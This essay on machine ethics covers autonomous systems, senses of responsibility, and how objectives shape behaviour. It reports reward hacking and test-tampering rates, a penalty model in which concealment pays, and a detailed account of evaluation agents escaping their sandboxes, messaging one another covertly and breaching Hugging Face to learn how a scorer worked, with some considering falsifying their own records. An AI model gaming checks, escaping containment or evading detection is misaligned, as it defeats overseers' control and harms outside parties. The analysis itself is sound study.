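# Ethical constraints in autonomous systems and responsibility for what those systems do

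## Autonomous systems and the senses of responsibility

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each one. Examples include a program that trades shares and a ship that steers itself around other ships. The system's builders choose what it pursues and what it must not do, but they do not choose each action it takes, and often could not have predicted it. Researchers in machine ethics ask how far moral requirements can be built into the machine itself. Moral philosophers and lawyers ask who has to answer for the harm it does anyway. In both debates, people use some words, especially "autonomy" and "responsibility", to mean quite different things.

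### Automation, autonomy and self-government

Automation means carrying out fixed steps. A washing machine fills, heats, turns and drains in an order its maker chose, and it would do the same with an empty drum. Autonomy, as engineers use the word, means selecting the steps. A robotic floor cleaner starts with the goal of a clean floor and finds a route through a room its maker never saw. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) calls a system autonomous if it is capable "to a certain extent" of unsupervised operation and decision-making. The extent can vary even within one machine. A cargo ship, for example, may run under remote control and steer for itself only when its radio link fails.

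Philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean self-government. In the Kantian tradition from which Czyszczoń (2025) starts in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, a moral agent legislates for himself or herself. A trading program falls far short of this because it selects orders but did not decide that profit was worth having. If it also keeps within some ethical limit, the motive comes from outside, from the designers, users and regulators that Charisi and colleagues list. The word is ambiguous enough that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) avoided the popular term "autonomous moral agent" in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines. An engineer who calls a ship autonomous claims only that it selects its own manoeuvres, which leaves open whether anyone could sensibly blame it for them.

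### Objective, policy and constraint

The floor cleaner's objective is the quantity that its makers built or trained it to increase, such as the area of floor it cleans on one battery charge. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. For example, it turns left when there is a wall ahead and dust to the left. A constraint is a condition that its actions must satisfy, no matter how much violating it would help achieve the objective.

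Suppose the cleaner is at the top of a staircase and can move forward, back, left or right. A constraint against driving over the edge removes "forward" from its options, so the policy picks from the other three moves even if most of the dust lies ahead. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) describe constraints as removing unethical actions from the pool of available ones. A penalty would instead take points off the cleaner's score for every fall, and enough dust on the staircase could outweigh the lost points.

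An engineer can write the cleaner's policy by hand, with rules such as "if the sensor detects a drop, stop and reverse." Anyone who reads the code can find that line, and after an accident an investigator can say whether the line was wrong or the sensor failed. Or the engineer can let the cleaner learn. It tries actions and receives a score for each, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside it until high-scoring actions become more likely. The code may then contain no line about stairs. What the cleaner does near a staircase depends on which situations came up in training and what the score rewarded.

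Rules fixed in advance suit settings that the designers can predict, and Charisi and colleagues see their main advantage as being that people can verify them before the system goes into use. The drawback is that a broad guideline must be reduced to one clear interpretation before a machine can follow it. Learning avoids this drawback but has another, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) call under-specification in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*. The system reaches its goal without explicit instructions for doing so, so its makers are less sure what it will do. One machine can combine the two approaches, for example by using a learned policy to choose its route and a hand-written rule to handle stairs.

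### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A rule that keeps a robotic floor cleaner from moving fast near stairs protects toddlers as well as the cleaner, so in some sense the machine has ethics built into it. The usual terms for the different senses come from the philosopher James Moor, who published them in 2006 and restated them several times. His 2009 magazine essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

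An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Examples are an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is near and a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. Vice can be implicit too, as in Moor's example of a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). Moor's model is a normal adult human.

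Under these definitions, a trading program that only pursues profit is an ethical-impact agent because its orders move prices that other people pay. A hard cap on the size of its orders, set to keep the market stable, makes it an implicit agent too. Moor (2007) pointed out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that one machine can be of several kinds. A surgical robot that halts its instrument at a boundary around an artery is an implicit agent solely because of that halt.

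A language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, is harder to classify. If its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, that looks like implicit agency. But it can also take a situation that nobody listed in advance, write out the considerations on each side, and act on the result. The 2007 paper allows for this, since it requires only that an explicit agent "act as if" it had general principles, and Moor accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. He also proposed testing a machine by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers. A language model can easily do well on that test because it produces fluent justifications on demand, but a good justification does not prove that the reasons in it produced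 the action. Czyszczoń still counts most current AI applications as implicit agents and regards explicit agency as largely a research programme. "Explicit, in the as-if sense" is probably the fairest label for a language-model agent that reasons about what it ought to do, and it does not imply that the system is a full agent.

Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that his distinction between implicit and explicit agents depends on how a machine reasons internally, which outsiders often cannot inspect. They propose a test that an outside observer could apply. A machine is an explicit agent if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory, but nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an action the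 theory counts as ethical.

Their own example, also a floor cleaner, shows why the label matters for blame. If the maker guarantees that the cleaner will never push a toddler down the stairs and it does, the cleaner is defective, much like a toaster that electrocutes someone, and ordinary product liability law can deal with it. If the maker can promise only that the cleaner generally avoids such things, one fall no longer proves a defect, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that existing law on compensation fits badly. This is somewhat uncomfortable, because if two makers' cleaners both behave well most of the time, the maker who can guarantee less benefits by being further from the simple case of a defective product.

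### Four senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about causes, jobs, law or blame. Porter and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, took these four senses from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and attached conditions to each.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome. To qualify, something only has to be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. People meet that test, and so do machines, storms and decisions made years earlier.

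Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that go with a position. It is mostly forward-looking, concerning what a person is supposed to do or prevent. Roles can be faulty, so Porter and colleagues ask whether the role is clear, whether it suits the context, whether the person can perform it and whether it conflicts with their other duties. For example, nobody can fill the role of a driver who must take over an automated car instantly.

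Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. A criminal conviction generally requires a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence, the basis of many civil claims in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind within the duty's scope.

Moral responsibility has a weaker sense, attributability, and a stronger one, accountability. An outcome is attributable to people who helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are also accountable, meaning that they deserve resentment or blame, only if they fell short of a moral duty or of the ordinary standard of care and respect for others.

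On this account, nobody is liable or to blame without being a cause, though being a cause is never enough. Actual practice does not always fit it. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical AI, accepts that such vicarious responsibility needs no causal contribution. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a captain who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. Perhaps this is only role responsibility, but the employer's case is harder to explain away because the employer has to pay compensation.

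Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have a task, but cannot have duties, be liable or be blamed. They base the legal part of this claim on the fact that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and the moral part on the argument that a machine cannot choose not to act as it does. Czyszczoń reports an opposing view from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, that even mindless artefacts can be moral agents, and Joanna Bryson's warning against that view, that it shifts blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of the algorithm. Companies, unlike machines, are legal persons, and Porter and colleagues treat them as moral agents through the people who make them up.

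### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues use an invented accident to show that one sense of responsibility can apply without another. An operator on shore is controlling a cargo ship with no crew. The operator sees that it is on course to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can correct the course. The ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system combines data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and echo-sounders, and uses a neural network to classify what lies ahead. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The network learned to cope with some loss of image quality, but not this much, and it fails to classify the other vessel in time. The crew of that vessel expect the ship to follow the international collision rules.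 Their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. They realise too late that it will not turn, and several of them die in the collision.

| Party | Causal | Role | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system | Yes: did not classify the vessel in time | A task only | None | None |
| Operator on shore | Yes: sent no control signal | Legal duty | Possible | Not for the missing signal; perhaps for raising no alarm |
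| Ship's owner | Yes: left the cameras in poor condition | Legal duty | Possible, including criminal offences | Plausible: could have maintained them and foreseen the risk |
| Ship's manufacturer | Yes: judged the system safe to install | Legal duty | Liable, in the authors' version | Plausible, depending on what it could foresee |

The operator had a duty and was part of the causal chain, but could do nothing about a dead connection, so the missing signal is not morally attributable to him or her. The answer might change if there had been some way to warn the other crew. Porter and colleagues stipulate that a claim against the manufacturer succeeds, so the manufacturer pays. They also explain that a lawyer might prefer to sue over the cameras because a neglected lens is easy to prove, while tracing a neural network's failure to a person's mistake is very hard. Compensation can therefore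 depend more on what can be proved than on who was at fault. The owner could also be prosecuted under British shipping rules for a strict-liability offence, which does not require proof of fault but allows a defence for those who took all reasonable precautions.

All of this, including the assignment of duties, is invented, so it doesn't indicate what a court would decide. It does show that naming a party in one column doesn't determine which party belongs in the other three.

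### The people in the chain

This collision involves most of the parties to the harm an autonomous system can do. The developer, here the technology company behind the collision-avoidance software, builds the system or a part of it. The integrator fits the parts together into a working product, as the shipbuilder did when it configured, installed and tested that software. The deployer, here the ship's owner, puts the product to use, and the operator supervises it while it runs. A user, such as a merchant with cargo on board, relies on what it does. The seafarers on the other vessel are affected outsiders, who had no say in any of this and suffered the worst of the harm.

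One party can hold several of these positions. A trading firm that writes and runs its own program is developer, integrator and deployer at once, and the affected outsiders are those who trade against it. In robotic surgery, the robot's maker, the hospital and the surgeon are usually separate parties, and the patient may never handle the machine.

Blame falls unevenly along the chain. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although investigators had also documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that the person nearest to the machine is the easiest to see and to sue, while people further back, who often had more control over the risk, are overlooked. In other cases nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility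 gap.

What the builders of an autonomous system did directly affects who is responsible for the harm it causes. If an integrator left out a safeguard it could easily have installed, that is a reason to hold the integrator accountable, and a machine that exceeds a limit its maker guaranteed looks defective. Any autonomous system that can hurt people therefore raises two questions. What can its makers build into it so that it pursues its goal without doing harm? And if it does harm anyway, who is responsible, and in which sense?

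## How the choice of objective shapes behaviour

If the robotic floor cleaner's objective is the area it cleans on one battery charge, it might have to choose between two routes. One cleans 40 square metres and goes around a vase, and the other cleans 41 and knocks the vase over. A cleaner that maximises its score takes the second route, and would do so even for one extra square centimetre, because breaking the vase does not lower the score. Its makers would never have agreed to that trade, but they left the vase out of the objective.

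A system that maximises an objective loses nothing by using up or breaking whatever the objective omits. A trading agent rewarded only for profit can therefore learn to spoof, which means placing orders it intends to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. Not everything omitted suffers, but things are at risk when sacrificing them raises the score, and a more capable system finds more ways to do that. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in four domains where stronger optimisation could raise the measured reward while performance on the intended goal fell.

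Adding the vase to the objective protects only the vase, not the lamp beside it. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that almost no stand-in measure for a designer's goal is "unhackable", meaning that raising the measure could never lower what the designer really wanted. The proof shows that a system could raise the measure while making the real outcome worse, but whether a particular system finds a way to do so depends on its designers' other choices.

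A system can score well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. In a well-known early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled the course collecting the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

### Four choices a designer makes

The first choice in setting an objective is how to measure success. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a set of data-entry tasks and left one task file empty. The models could read the checking program, which checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The program scored a fabricated summary as highly as a real one, whereas a check on content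 would have given it no credit.

Designers also choose which actions to make available to a system, but they often leave more available than they realise. OpenAI trained one agent on a task that required a social-media post with a particular time stamp, on a site with no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than the task needed, used that power to change the time, and received the reward.

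That reward also illustrates the third choice, the training data or environment, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely to recur. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding problems. After this training, every model gamed its specification more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat on it.

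More training does not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small text puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Models earned high visible rewards while failing on safety. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this, because the models had settled on a strategy that earned visible reward before they ever tried the safe one.

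The objective also affects when a system stops. If passing is the only good outcome, an agent with an impossible task has no reason to stop trying. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip or give up on a task they could not solve. This greatly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but other models showed no improvement or got slightly worse. It worked best in the data-entry setting, where the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

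### Tampering with a test

Suppose a coding agent has to get a program through an automated test, and its trainers reward a pass with 1 and anything else with 0. If honest work passes with probability 0.60 and tampering with the test passes with probability 0.95, tampering earns 0.35 more reward on average.

The trainers now add a penalty P for tampering, which applies whenever they catch it, and they catch it with probability q. The agent keeps its pass either way. Tampering then earns 0.95 − qP on average, and honest work is better only if

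0.60 > 0.95 − qP, which means qP > 0.35.

If the trainers catch one case in ten, the penalty P must exceed the value of 3.5 passes. An agent does not need to calculate this before acting, because the averages affect which behaviour the training procedure strengthens.

Small changes to the set-up move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | Honest pass rate | Chance of catching tampering | Penalty must exceed |
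|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| An agent caught tampering also loses its pass | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.55 |
| The task is impossible to do honestly | 0 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| The agent hides its tampering better | 0.60 | 0.02 | 17.5 |

The last row shows how a penalty can encourage concealment. Suppose the trainers set P at 5. Open tampering now earns 0.45, less than honest work, but if the agent finds a way to cut its chance of being caught, q, to 0.02, tampering earns 0.85, which is again more than honest work. Concealment was worth nothing before the penalty existed, and now it is worth 0.40 of a pass. A larger penalty makes concealment worth more. The trainers can raise P further to keep tampering less rewarding than honest work, but only while they know roughly how low q has gone, and a concealing agent hides that from them.

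Trainers can also close the gap by rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible. If such a report earned 0.5, the penalty needed in the third row would drop from 9.5 to 4.5. They can instead impose a constraint that makes the test files impossible to alter, so that the size of the gap no longer matters.

### How often models game their tests

Measured rates run from zero to every attempt, and the design of the measurement accounts for a good deal of the spread.

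Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, built tasks whose context makes it plain that the agent should do its own work, and planted a clue in each that leads to a shortcut. An agent might have to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken while a file with the coordinates sits elsewhere on the machine. Noticing the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. Across ten equally weighted categories, the overall rates for nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (One category, which measures how far a model shifts its estimates toward the user's views, is a score and not a frequency, so these are not quite shares of attempts.)

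An agent's average rate of cheating does not show how much the rate varies between kinds of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploitable flaws in 21 text games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

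The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess task to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can have an even larger effect. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases under its developer's own harness and 96.6% under a general one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed.

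In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in the next step. These systems can evidently state a rule without following it.

Other tests give much lower figures. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers somewhat older models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found gaming far more common when the problem statement was ambiguous, though it had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. Results vary so much that it is unwise to quote any single figure as the rate at which AI systems cheat. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

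Gaming can also spoil the measurement of what a system is able to do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended on how it scored such attempts:

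| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Each row covers the same model and the same runs. Only the evaluators' definition of success changed, yet the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Training a model on the third definition would reward it for cheating.

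### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

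The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a named weakness in a piece of software to retrieve data called a flag. The instructions allowed only that weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly alone in a sealed-off computer. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By METR's count, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

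Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the named weakness. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they went into Hugging Face largely to find information about how the scorer worked, rather than answers. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% ran small trials of it.

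OpenAI had never built that check, and the flags the agents already had would have earned full marks without the intrusion. This is an extreme form of the concealment problem from the test-tampering example, since merely expecting a penalty for being caught led hundreds of agents to work on avoiding detection.

The two organisations weight the motives slightly differently. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that around 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. AI tools did the classifying, and METR's staff had no time to check it in detail. The staff also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI set the period they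 could examine and could redact non-public information. On either account, most of these agents were trying to get a pass in a way OpenAI had ruled out.

Agents do not always behave as if they were maximising their own scores. Several agents agreed to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. Training produces a policy, and that policy can carry previously rewarded habits into situations where they are no longer rewarded.

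### The choices that made it possible

OpenAI's investigation traces much of the behaviour to decisions by its staff. One was to run tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The set-up did not reward agents for giving up on a task. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

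OpenAI had also switched off safeguards, for the sensible reason that it wanted to measure the most the models could do. But in later tests, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the company, monitors read models' written reasoning, but OpenAI had not applied them to these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved them with hindsight, so the ones it had in July might have done less well.

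The agents were also less isolated than intended. OpenAI gave them a shared service for installing software, which had its own internet connection, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out.

OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, during training, had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. This kind of cheating, and probing of the surrounding systems, became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model.

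There were warnings from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the software service had failed, staff found that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

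### "The machine found it by itself"

One might object that none of this makes the designers part of the explanation. No one at OpenAI told an agent to attack Hugging Face. The instructions forbade other routes, the flaws were previously unknown, and the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. On this view, the agents found the route by themselves, so an explanation of the attack need only describe the agents.

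The premise is largely true. The agents did find the route, and a full account of the breach has to include what they did at each step. But the conclusion does not follow, because why they took this route is a separate question from why they were looking for one at all. They were looking because the tasks were unsolvable, the budgets were long, stopping earned no reward and earlier training had rewarded cheating. Reinforcement learning works by searching, and people use it because it finds things they did not think of. When a designer sets up a search, decides what counts as success and leaves a forbidden route open, those choices help explain why the search ended there, even if nobody knew the route existed.

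The hundredfold difference is the best evidence that the agents' behaviour did not come from the machine alone. If it had, changing the instructions and software around a model should have made little difference. Phan and colleagues also found that one sentence in a chess prompt was enough to change how often agents cheated. The hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own, and the company has some interest in showing that its public products are safer than its experiments. But that interest does little to support the objection, because the figure also shows how much depended on OpenAI's choices.

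The objection is stronger for individual agents. Under much the same conditions, some agents read the message board, wrote that what they saw was unethical and left it alone. OpenAI's decisions don't explain why one agent left and another stayed. Designers' choices explain how often agents act in a certain way better than why a particular agent did so, much as a badly designed junction explains why a town has so many crashes but not why a particular driver crashed.

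People who are part of the explanation for an outcome are causally responsible for it, but whether they are at fault also depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen. In April, it would have been hard to foresee that agents would attack an outside company to learn about a scorer that did not exist. But by 7 July, when the evaluations restarted, OpenAI staff had already seen agents leaving each other messages, reaching the internet and taking over the service that was supposed to contain them.

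## Whether ethics can be written as constraints, and who decides them

OpenAI meant its ban on other routes to the flag as a constraint, but for many of its agents the ban worked only as a penalty. Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar distinction between ruling an act out and giving it negative weight.

### Forbidding an act and weighing its cost

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known account of moral constraints that rule out certain acts. According to the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022), he understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". Pomona College's lecture notes, *Nozick on rights*, illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people by executing one. The sheriff ought to carry out the execution if his goal is to minimize innocent deaths, but he may not if the right not to be killed is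 a side constraint, because a side constraint limits his own actions rather than setting a goal for him to promote.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the philosopher Tarsney tests for moral constraints by asking whether someone should do one act of a certain kind to prevent several later acts of the same kind. Anyone who accepts a constraint against such acts answers no.

A system that weighs harms, by contrast, will always accept a greater harm to prevent enough lesser ones. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give the example of a machine that scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100. It treats ten injuries as being as bad as one death, which does not match most people's intuitions. If its designers score a death at −100,000 instead, it will still let someone die to prevent 10,001 injuries.

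Adding up harms is more troubling when the smaller harms are trivial. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues retell T. M. Scanlon's story of Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Suppose a machine scores his pain at −1,000 and each viewer's annoyance at −0.001. It would rescue him if 900,000 people were watching, but not if 1.1 million were. A designer who thinks the size of the audience shouldn't matter needs a method other than adding up the harms.

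A rule called a "law" can be programmed as a penalty rather than a constraint. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The robot's software predicted the results of each plan and gave any breach of a law a large negative score, the largest being for harm to a human. Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a robot that can reach only one of two people in danger must break it. Constraints that only forbid acts avoid this conflict as long as doing nothing is safe, but doing nothing isn't safe for a crewless ship already heading towards another vessel.

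Few people think that every constraint should hold whatever the stakes. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Someone can consistently hold that a sheriff may not kill one person to save ten but may do so to save ten million, and Nozick left open whether constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe. There is a practical case for making constraints stricter for machines. If a system will break a constraint when it estimates that the stakes are high enough, anyone who can manipulate that estimate can make it break the constraint.

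### The argument that ethics cannot be codified

Someone has to state a constraint before an engineer can build it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can state morality in full. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as attentive to other people's feelings. But sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, because another person has a right that matters more. A truly kind person can tell when this is so, which takes a sense of fairness as well as gentleness. Any other two virtues can also bear on the same case in this way. McDowell thinks that if people tried to write down what they know about such cases, even subtle rules would eventually give answers that the people who wrote them found wrong.

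McDowell disputes the assumption that consistent behaviour must come from some rule, even one nobody has managed to write down. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything this person wrote up to 1,000 fitted the rule we had in mind, but that did not show that the rule was guiding them. If we can't prove that a hidden formula drives behaviour even in arithmetic, McDowell argues, it is only a prejudice to insist that one must lie behind good moral judgement. His argument removes a reason for expecting a moral code to exist, but it does not prove that there is none.

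Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply this to autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better technology could never remove. In outline, it runs:

1. Acting rightly takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules.
3. A machine can only follow rules that its makers have given it.

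If all of this is true, nobody can rely on a machine to act rightly. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), observes that Purves and colleagues focus on the claim about moral judgement and say little about the claim about machines. The claim about machines is less plausible now than when they made it.

**Do machines only follow given rules?** Danaher points out that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Purves and colleagues rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge in human decisions. But today's language models usually recognise tact and irony, even though nobody wrote them a list of rules for either. A trained network does still execute instructions, as a defender of the argument can insist, but those instructions are for multiplying numbers,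 and McDowell's doubt was about lists of moral principles. He did not deny that a physical process such as a brain can produce good judgement.

Fisher and colleagues note that learning requires training examples with correct answers, on which even moral philosophers disagree, and that the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. Like the person who wrote 1,004, a system can also behave well in every test and still go wrong in the next case. A designer who turns to learning because morality cannot be written as rules therefore gives up much of the assurance that explicit rules offered.

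McDowell's claim concerns an adult's entire moral outlook, but a surgical robot needs very little of that to keep its instrument away from an artery. Nallur suggests writing separate ethics for separate domains as a step towards machines that behave ethically. He describes an early medical program that learned rules from cases in biomedical ethics. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The nurse could ignore the advice, and the developers never tried the program on a ward.

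Some domains look small but require open-ended judgements. The laws of war, for example, require the harm from an attack to be proportionate to its military purpose, and Nallur says no known software of this kind could make the inference needed to judge that. A short list of rules is also enough only while the machine stays where its designers expected it to be, and the agents that OpenAI put in sealed-off computers did not stay there.

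Preventing wrongs doesn't always take moral judgement. A locked medicine cabinet prevents poisonings, and a constraint can likewise stop a trading program from placing a kind of order that its firm has ruled out, without making the program honest. But doing right sometimes means acting. The locked cabinet also keeps medicine from someone who urgently needs it, and a person with judgement would know when to break it open.

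I don't think any of this refutes the argument, but the argument is much narrower than it first appears. It gives reason to doubt that people can write down a complete ethics for a machine that goes anywhere and does anything, and little reason to leave out the constraints they can state.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues raise a separate objection that would apply even if a machine always chose the right act. They hold that anyone who fights in a just war must act for the right moral reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all because it has none of the attitudes involved in taking something as a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier. He might obey every rule of war, but we would still be uneasy about sending him, and more uneasy about a policy of sending thousands like him.

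Danaher uses invented error rates to test the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. A human soldier with sound moral judgement but slow reactions picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier picks 200 wrong targets and the machine 50, so anyone who still prefers the soldier has to explain why the quality of his reasoning is worth 150 more lives. Purves and colleagues regard the lack of right reasons as a strong consideration against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, replies that soldiers do not always act ideally either, and argues that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable.

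For most people affected by a machine's actions, what it does probably matters far more than why. A surgical patient wants the robot to avoid the artery. Bad motives do matter to victims, since someone shot out of racial hatred can object to the hatred as well as the injury. But a machine that has no good motives has no hatred either, even if its designers do.

Fisher and colleagues ask whether a moral machine must get only the "how" of right action correct, or also the "why". Aside from questions of virtue, the "why" matters in practice because the machine's 5% error rate may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. A soldier who spares civilians because they are civilians has some chance of recognising one in unfamiliar clothes. A machine that learned to spare people without uniforms may do equally well in every test but fail when the enemy stops wearing uniforms.

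### Constraints when the outcome is uncertain

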